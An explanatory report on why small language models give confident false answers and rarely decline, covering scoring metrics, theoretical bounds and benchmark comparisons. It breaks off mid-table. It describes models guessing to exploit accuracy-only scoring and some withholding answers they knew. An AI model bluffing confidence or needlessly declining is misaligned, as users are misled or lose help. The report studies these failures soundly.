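# Why small language models overestimate what they know, and why they seldom decline to answer

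## What it means for a small model to know, guess or decline

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes how likely each possible next word is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The best-known chatbots run on very large models in data centres. Small language models, here meaning those with up to about 14 billion parameters, can run on a single graphics card or a laptop, and the smallest can run on a phone. They store fewer facts than large models do. When asked about an obscure town or a minor politician, a small model often answers as fluently as it would about the capital of France, but with an invented date or birthplace.

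Researchers call a fluent, plausible but false statement a hallucination. They call it abstention when a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question has no supported answer. A model that abstains more hallucinates less, but it also withholds some answers it would have got right, so a study's findings depend heavily on how it counts these two effects.

### Parameters and the stages of training

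A parameter is a number that a model uses in its calculations. The "8B" in a name such as Llama-3.1-8B gives the number of parameters in billions, as Tom's Hardware's *A primer on key AI LLM concepts* explains. *Un paramètre d’IA, qu’est-ce que c’est*, from the French technology site Clubic, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of". Billions of parameters together give "France" a high probability, but nobody could pick out a single one that contains Paris. Each piece of knowledge depends on many parameters, which also contribute to other pieces of knowledge.

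A model answers every question by calculating a probability for each possible next word. It has no index of facts to search first, so it runs the same calculation for a question about a town absent from its training text as for one about Paris, with no separate outcome for "nothing found". It can reply "I don't know" only if training has made those words a likely continuation.

Training sets a model's parameters in stages, each starting from the values the previous stage left. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. The program predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the token that came next more probable. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives a pretraining figure of about 22 trillion tokens for the versions with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters. After pretraining, a model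 can continue almost any text, but it may well follow a question with more questions.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. The 3-billion-parameter model in *Instella* (2025) went through 2.3 million such pairs three times. Preference training usually comes next. The developer supplies two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Instella used this stage for the broad aim of making outputs "helpful, accurate, and safe", while the K2-Horizon developers used a brief one for the narrower purpose of stopping their small models from falling into repetitive loops. A pair could also rank "I don't know" above a wrong name. Many developers now also add one or more stages of midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and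 Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and the later training, typically on more specialised text.

Models seem to acquire factual knowledge mainly in pretraining and learn to use it in fine-tuning, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) concluded from controlled experiments in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* If that is right, a model's stock of facts is nearly settled before fine-tuning begins, but its habit of answering or declining can still change. Research on abstention has accordingly concentrated on the later stages. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), found many methods for fine-tuning, preference training and use when the model answers, but no study of abstention in pretraining.

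### What counts as knowing

Researchers usually test whether a model knows a fact by asking for it several times. The answers can differ under sampling, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less probable tokens come up. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token. As a working definition, a model knows an answer if it gives the right one in most of several samples. Its knowledge boundary separates the questions it can answer reliably from those it cannot.

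Gekhman and colleagues ran a fine-grained version of this test on PaLM 2-S, a Google model whose parameter count the company has not published. They gave the model each question after ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones. They then sorted the questions into four grades: HighlyKnown (24%), MaybeKnown (23%), WeaklyKnown (17%) and Unknown (36%). The founder of Science of Mind was HighlyKnown, as the model answered Ernest Holmes every time. The capital of Toledo District was MaybeKnown, because the greedy answer changed with the worked examples, sometimes Belmopan and sometimes the correct Punta Gorda. Scott McGrew's occupation was WeaklyKnown, because the greedy answers were film director and actor, and only sampling produced the correct "journalist". The location of a place called Benedict was Unknown, because the model guessed Louisiana,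 New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which are all believable answers, but never the correct Hubbard County.

Studies set different thresholds for counting a question as known. Gekhman and colleagues require only one correct answer in the 170 attempts. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) requires a mean accuracy of about 80%, with stable answers, for a question to count as mastered. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, require six correct answers out of six. A model that names Scott McGrew's job once in 170 attempts knows it by the first standard but not by the other two, so percentages of "known" questions from different papers are not directly comparable. The lenient standard is useful in fine-tuning research, where an unknown example is one whose answer the model could not produce before fine-tuning. Researchers can credibly say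 that the model could not produce an answer only if they tried many times.

Without an answer key, consistent answers are weak evidence that a model knows something. *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the questions a model does not know into those where its wrong answers change with every sample and those where it repeats the same wrong answer, which the paper labels "Confident Unknown". A user who asks a question twice will detect only the first kind of error.

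Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence can be a figure that the model states or one that researchers compute from its probabilities. If a model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, it overestimates what it knows. Anyone can measure overestimation in this sense without assuming anything about self-awareness.

### Two failures under one name

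"Hallucinating about what it knows" can mean either that a model answers as if it held a fact it lacks, or that it holds the fact and still gets it wrong. Simhi and colleagues separated these cases in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They first asked each question under a neutral prompt, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. If the right answer never appeared, they attributed the error to a lack of knowledge. If it appeared all six times, they treated the fact as known and changed the text around the question. The mildest change was an instruction to give factual and precise answers, and the harshest was to put three wrong question-and-answer pairs before the real question.

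With every change of wording, the models gave wrong replies to some questions whose answers they knew well. The share ranged from 4% to 24%, and for each model it was highest under the harshest wording. Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under ordinary conditions but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be factual. This odd result is a reason not to read too much into any single prompt.

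Errors on known facts and errors from ignorance need different remedies. Adding a line that told the model to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model, the question set and the wording. The same line corrected about 3% of the errors from ignorance at best. An instruction cannot supply a fact the model lacks, so the model has to abstain or consult an outside source. When the model does know the fact, abstaining would lose an answer it could have got right. The study covers only the two ends of the scale, however, and leaves out questions that a model gets right in, say, three tries out of six. For those, the difference between lacking a fact and failing to recall it is much less clear.

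From here on, the main subject is models answering when they don't know the fact. Small models know fewer facts than larger ones, and answering without the fact is the failure that declining to answer can prevent.

### Abstention and policy refusal

In their survey, Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer, and they group the reasons under the query, the model and human values. "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" falls under the query, because no person or model could know the answer. A question about Christoph Schlingensief's occupation has an answer (he was a German film and theatre director), but it can fall under the model, which may have seen his name too rarely to answer with confidence. The human values group includes requests that threaten someone's safety or privacy.

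The survey also formalizes this. A system's designer scores each exchange from 0 to 1 on whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply agree with human values. The model abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers normally if all three are 1. In all other cases, the response depends on a rule the designer chooses, and the model may abstain only partially, for example by giving a guess with a disclaimer.

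The wide sense of abstention is convenient for someone building a chatbot, because the user goes without an answer in every case, but it combines two things that a study of ignorance needs to separate. This report therefore uses "abstention" for only the first two groups, and "policy refusal" for declining because a rule forbids the request, whatever the model knows. A model that replies that it does not know Schlingensief's occupation is abstaining. A model that declines to explain how to break into a neighbour's email account is making a policy refusal, and it may well know every step. Teaching the first model Schlingensief's occupation would remove its reason to abstain, whereas the second would still refuse if it learned more about email. The wording of a reply does not reliably distinguish the two, since "I can't help with that" fits both.

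### One change, several scores

Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions. Before its developer trains it to abstain, it answers all 100 and gets 22 right, two of them by luck, and 78 wrong. After the training, it gets 18 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 70, including two it knew. The table shows the scores for both versions and for a model that abstains on every question.

| Measure | Calculation | Before | After | Abstains on all |
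|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Share of wrong answers | wrong ÷ all questions | 78% | 12% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 78 of 78, 100% | 12 of 82, about 15% | 0% |
| Over-abstention | known questions declined ÷ known questions | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Accuracy when answering | right ÷ questions answered | 22% | 60% | undefined |

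The training lowered accuracy, so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy alone would put the version with 78 false answers first. Such a ranking rewards guessing. But the training also greatly reduced the share of wrong answers, and the model gave less than a sixth as many false answers as before. Over-abstention rose modestly. The model that never answers gets the worst possible over-abstention score, 20 of 20, although its share of wrong answers and its hallucination rate are both a perfect 0%.

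The table's definition of hallucination rate comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, which also counts partly correct answers among those not answered correctly. The hallucination rate can be high even when the share of wrong answers is low, though the two move roughly together in the example. A larger model that knows the answers to 90 of the 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other ten would give fewer wrong answers than the trained small model (10 against 12) but have a higher hallucination rate (100% against 15%). The share of wrong answers depends on both how much a model knows and what it does when it does not know. The hallucination rate measures only what it does when it does not know, so it is the better measure of the habit of guessing, although a user who only wants to avoid false statements has more reason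 to look at the share of wrong answers.

Papers use "hallucination rate" both for wrong answers as a share of all questions and for wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the first definition. So does *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test that compares models' replies with reference descriptions, and the choice makes a large difference to its results. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each matched the reference on 38.80% of questions. Their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67% of all questions, but about 49% and 96% of those not answered correctly. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma fewer than 3%.

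Jackson and colleagues also calculate a single score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers per 100 questions. The invented model's score rises from −56 to +6. A model that never answers would score 0, which they note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

A score of that kind needs over-abstention reported beside it, and over-abstention is the hardest of these figures to obtain. Grading the replies gives a count of 70 abstentions, but doesn't show that the model knew the answers to two of those questions and not to the other 68. Finding that out requires sampling the model on the same questions before the training, and repeating this for every other model, because a question that one model should decline may be easy for another. The formula from Wen and colleagues starts from human labels of which questions a system should answer. It doesn't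 account for lucky guesses, because it counts any response to a question that calls for abstention as either an abstention or an error. *KGHaluBench* takes the equal scores of Llama and Gemma as a sign of equal knowledge, but Llama may have known some of the answers it withheld.

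## Theory: why a model guesses, and what its size changes

Pretraining rewards a model for continuing text the way people wrote it, and people seldom write "I don't know" at the points where a particular model lacks a fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues based a theorem on that mismatch in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), then revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment on scoring in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining produces false statements even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual ways of scoring models give developers little reason to train models to stop making them. Neither claim depends directly on a model's size, which matters mainly because each parameter can store only a limited amount of information.

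### Generating is at least as hard as judging

A model that never makes a false statement is easy to build. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or only recite passages from an accurate training text. A proof that pretrained models make errors has to allow for these cases, so Kalai and colleagues start from the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

They take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, and divide them into valid texts and errors. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from accurate text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. The judge passes a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the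 model's rate of false statements to the judge's rate of mistakes:

false statements ≥ 2 × misjudgements − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is about 1/364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of accurate text that does.

Suppose accurate text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 500 of them. For the other 500, it has learned only that a date belongs there, so it spreads its probability evenly over the year. When used to judge whether statements are true, the model rejects the correct dates for those 500 people, which make up a quarter of the test, and classifies everything else correctly. Doubling that error rate gives 50%, and δ is zero here, so by the theorem at least 49.7% of the model's generated statements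 are false. The actual rate is 49.9% rather than 50% because a random date is occasionally correct.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Half of the test items are errors, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the judge wrongly passes an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice its share of the test. If the judge wrongly rejects a valid text, the model gives that text too little probability, and in a calibrated model most of the missing probability has gone to errors.

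If the same model instead outputs "I don't know" for the 500 people whose birthdays it never learned, it makes no false statements. The accurate text always gives a date and the model now gives one only half the time, so δ rises to one half, and the result is consistent with the theorem. Pretraining works against this gap because it penalises a model for assigning low probability to its training text. A model that outputs "I don't know" where the text has a date incurs that penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the model's probabilities above the cut-off would reduce the penalty, so training should tend to remove the gap. A well-fitted pretrained model therefore declines about as often as its training text does, whether or not it has learned the fact.

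Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against extreme cases in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. A model that always says "I don't know" is poorly calibrated, with a δ close to 1. A model that recites accurate training text is calibrated, but it also perfectly distinguishes valid from invalid statements, so the lower bound on its errors is zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit their claim that hallucination is inevitable to base models, which have had only pretraining. A system that answered only the questions in its database and output "I don't know" for the rest would never hallucinate, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

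### Facts that appear once

A model can't work out a birthday it has never read, because birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like this, the bound depends on how often a question concerns a fact that is missing from the training text. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but for the same kind of problem, Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item will be new as roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far.

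Kalai and colleagues apply this to training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The 20% is a share of all the training examples, so a birthday that appears 500 times counts 500 times in the total. The full formula also subtracts 2/364, δ and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If δ is zero, the bound is about 18% with a hundred million examples but under 8% with one million, so the theorem gives a strong bound only for very large collections of text.

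A model can get a fact right even if it appears only once in the training text. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal learner that memorises every fact it meets, even a single time, and picks at random among the possible answers for everything else. Its error rate is almost exactly the share of facts seen once, so the bound is nearly as tight as it can be. The bound comes from gaps in the text, so a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 2 trillion have the same minimum error rate if they train on the same text. The smaller one is much more likely to exceed that minimum, because it cannot memorise everything it reads.

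### Models too weak for the pattern

Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound for models that cannot represent what the text contains. They define opt(G) as the lowest misjudgement rate any model in a family G can reach, whatever its parameter values. The rate of false statements is at least twice opt(G), minus the same small terms as before.

Their example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model gives them the same completion probabilities, and at least half its completions of the two will be wrong however much text it trains on. Modern language models can have trouble counting letters because they handle text as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2"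 or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out, gets the right answer, 1.

A family of models with few parameters can represent fewer functions, so even its best member may misclassify texts that a larger model gets right. Kalai and colleagues do not work out opt(G) for any number of parameters, but a simple counting argument shows how size limits the facts a model can store. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) notes that a model with W parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) possible settings. If the model has to store one of v possible values for each of n items, there are v^n possible sets of facts, and each needs its own setting, so bW must be at least n × log₂ v. A birthday has 365 possible values and takes about 8.5 bits, and doubling the number of birthdays doubles the minimum number of parameters.

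### How much a parameter can hold

Trained models store far fewer bits of fact than their parameters occupy on disk. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this using biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, almost all picked at random. They trained models from scratch on these biographies alone, then calculated the minimum number of bits a model would need to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times, a GPT-2 design stored 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits, a common way to fit a model onto a small device, reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

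In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in GPT-style models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding whatever a model could work out by generalising. They measured memorised data of any kind, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that a model can give in answer to questions, which may account for part of the difference.

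The table applies these rates to a model with 2 billion parameters.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Total for 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 7.2 billion bits (900 MB) |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 4 billion bits (500 MB) |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 2 billion bits (250 MB) |
| Parameters compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 1.4 billion bits (175 MB) |
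| Each fact seen 100 times, among seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 0.1 billion bits (12.5 MB) |

Each invented biography takes about 48 bits, not counting the name, so four billion bits would hold about 80 million of them. The total in the last row drops to about 2 million because Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in junk text cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. The loss was much smaller for facts that appeared more often. Capacity fell by a factor of 3 for facts that appeared 300 times and 1.3 for those that appeared 1,000 times, so the loss is greatest for obscure facts. Real training text is also a mixture of useful facts and junk, and a real model has to store grammar and reasoning skills too. The higher totals are therefore upper limits, and a 2-billion-parameter model probably holds much less.

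Released models seem to have the same limit. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested open models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models showed no statistically detectable improvement over older ones of the same size. Li argues that better training has packed more reasoning into small models but cannot do the same for facts. A model that has narrowed an institution's founding year to the last five centuries still needs about nine bits of information to identify the exact year, and it cannot get them by reasoning.

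### Why a full memory produces confident errors

Limited space explains why a small model forgets facts, but not why it fails to detect that they are missing. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied this in a setting that removes the source of error identified in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. A model has to estimate the probability that a claim belongs to a fixed set of facts from its training. Every other claim counts as false, and the model trains on both true and false claims. With unlimited memory, it could get every claim right.

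Guo and Li then limit the model's memory and ask how it should assign confidence to minimize the average penalty for misplacing it. They prove that the best arrangement gives the same high confidence to every true fact and to a fraction q of the false claims, and zero confidence to the other false claims. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. It is like checking guests against a list of only the last few digits of their passport numbers, which lets in every guest and any stranger whose digits match.

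With 10 bits of memory per fact, a model accepts about one false claim in 1,024 as true, and with 5 bits it accepts one in 32. At 5 bits, if the model never saw a person's birthday, it would be as confident in about 11 of the 365 possible dates as in a memorised birthday. A confidence cut-off cannot remove these errors, because any cut-off that accepts the true facts also accepts false claims held with the same confidence. Guo and Li extend the result to every rule that accepts or rejects claims. Once the memory is fixed and fully used, a rule that accepts fewer false claims must also reject more true ones, which increases over-abstention.

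Their experiments come close to the predicted pattern. They trained tiny models, the largest with 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters, and the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 10,000 invented ID numbers or real book numbers. The fine-tuned models used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They stored at most about 0.27 bits per trained parameter, far below Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits, partly because this kind of fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added parameters. So a model can have much less memory available for a set of facts than its size suggests. The result applies to facts without any pattern, though, and real questions contain clues that random strings lack. For example, a very common name makes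 it more likely that the model has read about the person.

### When answering pays

After pretraining, a developer can train a model to abstain, and whether this improves its score depends on the marking. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average. That is above zero when p(1 + k) > k, so the model should answer only if

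p > k/(1 + k)

This is the answer threshold. The last column of the table gives the average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty k | Answer threshold | Average score at p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

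When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing is worthwhile even if the chance of being right is one in 365, as with a random birthday. Most tests of language models are marked this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

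A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's estimate of p is roughly right. If a model puts its chance of being right at 90% when it is really 60%, it will answer at k = 3, because its estimate implies an average gain of 0.6 points, but it will lose 0.6 on average. The same formula can serve as a reward during training.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't apply the threshold unless it is given the penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which state the marking scheme in the prompt. In their experiment, the prompt stated the credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and abstaining 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct, which is the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

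One experiment tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four large commercial models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and replies "I don't know" if its answers disagree. Without a stated marking scheme, the remedy reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. Anyone ranking models by accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9 for each wrong answer, the remedy improved every model's score. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30 and Grok 4 from 0.22 to 0.26.

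The remedy also did better, by one or two percentage points, when the researchers told the model that wrong answers carried no penalty. This result has little bearing on abstention because they had changed the remedy for that case so that the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

Stating the marking scheme in the prompt changed the results even without the remedy. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's ordinary answers scored 0.02 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% of questions right under the ordinary prompt and 46% when told to make its best guess, so it had been withholding some answers it could have got right. GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, also overtook o4-mini in accuracy once the prompt told both to guess. Even so, all four large models remained overconfident. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, their scores without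 the remedy were below the zero that a model would get by never answering.

The experiment included no model known to be small. A model with 2 billion parameters might not follow an instruction about penalties, let alone estimate its chances of being right well enough to apply that instruction. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

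### Whether a small model can know its limits more easily

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the preprint, argues that a model doesn't need the intelligence of a larger one to avoid hallucinating, and that a small model may even find it easier to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to determine how confident it is. The post adds that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

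The argument is sound when the model lacks a whole domain, such as the Māori language. The language of a question is obvious from its first few words, and a single rule (decline if the question is in Māori) covers every case. The rule takes almost no memory, and it cannot make the model decline questions it could have answered, because the model knows no Māori. The developer still has to teach the rule after pretraining, since a base model will tend to continue Māori text rather than decline.

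The argument is harder to sustain for half-learned facts. When Gekhman and colleagues asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right town and sometimes the wrong one. The wording of that question doesn't distinguish it from questions about capitals that the model has fully learned. Declining in the right cases therefore requires some information about which facts the model has learned. By Guo and Li's result, separating true claims from false ones takes memory for each fact, and a small model has the least memory to spare. In Li's account, accuracy at each level of obscurity rises gradually as models grow, so models of every size have only partly learned some facts. For a small model these facts are less obscure, and users are presumably more likely to ask about them.

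The remark about computation is true but doesn't help much, because calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that gets 20 of 100 questions right and states a confidence of 20% every time is perfectly calibrated. With a penalty of 1, it should abstain on all 100 questions, including the 20 it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model that treats all texts as equally likely has a δ of zero on their own measure, even though it has learned nothing about the language. To abstain usefully, a model has to be more confident about the facts it has learned than about those it hasn't, and calibration doesn't guarantee this.

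### What the bounds leave open

The theorems give minimum error rates under stated conditions, not predictions for individual models. Applying the birthday bound to a real model would require counting how often each fact appears in its training text, which few developers publish. The bound also requires δ to be small, which may not hold after fine-tuning. OpenAI's plots, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A model that is no longer calibrated could hallucinate rarely or constantly without violating the bound.

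The argument about scoring is also incomplete. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but it does not show whether developers trained their models to guess for that reason, or how much less the models would guess if the scoring changed.

The theory also allows large differences between models of similar size. In the *KGHaluBench* results, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer more than ten times as often as Gemma-2-9B, although their accuracy was the same. Both results are compatible with every bound described here, and a difference of about a billion parameters is unlikely to explain the gap.

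## Comparisons of released models of different sizes

A small model might give more false answers than a large one only because it knows less, or also because it is more inclined to answer when it doesn't know. Tests of released models show that larger models know more, but not that they consistently guess less. One model with 8 billion parameters declines to answer far more readily than one with a trillion, while other models with about 8 billion hardly ever decline.

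### Early findings on scale

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The models either answered multiple-choice questions or gave their own answers and then estimated the probability that those answers were true. The larger models were better calibrated on the multiple-choice questions and better at judging their own answers. On this evidence, a small model knows less and is also worse at estimating what it knows.

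Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about large models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families and found that the smaller and earlier models often avoided questions, whereas the larger and more heavily trained ones more often gave plausible wrong answers. The study counted any reply that did not attempt an answer as avoidance, even if the reply did not admit ignorance.

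Both findings can be true because Kadavath and colleagues measured probabilities that a model computes when researchers ask for them, while Zhou and colleagues measured what models write in reply to a question. A large model may estimate its chance of being right fairly well and still answer every time, if its training has favoured answering.

### Obscure but real facts

In *AA-Omniscience*, the test of expert-level questions, Jackson and colleagues gave the models no documents or web access. They told each model in the prompt that admitting it did not know was better than giving a wrong answer. Among the models with published sizes, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but the larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's small model, Nemotron Nano 9B V2, got a better overall score (right answers minus wrong ones) than other models of similar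 or larger size. A small model knows few of these facts, so it can gain few points from right answers and scores well mainly by declining to answer.

Among the commercial models in the same test, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16%. But GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Haiku's was 26%, which works out to about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and 22 for Haiku. Neither developer publishes parameter counts, so the comparison shows only that one model can have much less knowledge than another and still guess much less often.

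The hallucination rate is an imperfect way to compare models of different sizes, because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. GPT-5's rate covers the 61% of questions it did not answer correctly, while Haiku's covers 84%, presumably including many that GPT-5 answered correctly. A model may be more likely to decline a question about something wholly unfamiliar than one about something it has half learned, so the rates could differ even if two models responded alike to equally familiar questions. Jackson and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty of the set by testing the questions on leading models, which may have narrowed the accuracy gap between large and small models.

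*KGHaluBench* draws its questions from Wikidata, a public database of people, places, works and events. Each question names a randomly chosen entry and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. Software first checks whether the overview resembles a reference description, and only then whether the three facts are right. Each model completed ten runs of 150 questions.

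The table shows first-check results, as shares of all questions, for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B (given earlier) and five other open models. The hallucination rate in the last column counts a mismatched overview as a wrong answer.

| Model | Parameters | Matched the reference | Declined | Did not match | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 49% |
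| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 20 billion | 22.2% | 55.9% | 21.8% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 68.2% | 6.4% | 25.4% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 43.6% | 3.3% | 53.2% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 55.4% | 37.9% | 6.8% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 75.9% | 0.6% | 23.5% | 98% |

Larger models generally recognised more of the entries, but the hallucination rate did not consistently rise or fall with size. Kimi K2 recognised almost twice as many entries as Gemma-2-9B, and both wrote an overview nearly every time they did not recognise the name. Even among the Llama models, the rate was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 80% for the 70-billion one and 15% for the largest. The software agreed with human judges on 79% of overviews, so small differences in the table mean little, but these differences are large.

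Small models do much worse on the benchmark's own measure, which counts mismatched overviews as a share of the questions a model answered. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters averaged 54.75%, and the larger proprietary models averaged 11.91%. Knowledge and guessing both affect this figure. Gemma-2-9B and Kimi K2 both almost never decline, but Gemma-2-9B scores 60% and Kimi K2 scores 24% because Kimi K2 knows more of the entries. Even when the small models described the right person or thing, they got about half of the requested facts wrong, roughly 25 percentage points more than the larger proprietary models.

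OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, the question set from Kalai and colleagues' experiment. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Their hallucination rates (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) are about 99% and 33%. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, so "mini" shows only how the company positions them. The figures do show that a developer can cut wrong answers by about two-thirds from one model to another with little change in accuracy.

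### Questions with no answer

A model may be able to answer a question about a real but obscure fact, so it isn't always clear whether it should decline. Several tests avoid this problem by including questions that nobody could answer. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines 867 answerable questions, taken from public sets on trivia, science, medicine, common sense and multi-step reasoning, with 213 that have no supported answer. Some of these 213 are about invented things, such as a mural called "Northern Survey" in the Alderport civic hall. Others leave out a necessary detail, for example by asking which of two identical folders someone moved.

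Each of the nine models had to answer, abstain or refuse on policy grounds. The table lists them by size. The last column shows the hallucination rate on only the answerable questions, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Parameters | Correct on answerable | Abstained on answerable | Abstained on unanswerable | Hallucination rate on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Base | 0.25 billion | 29.6% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
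| FLAN-T5-Large | 0.78 billion | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 8.2% | 12.5% | 46.5% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 27.7% | 32.9% | 80.8% | 55% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 3 billion | 20.1% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
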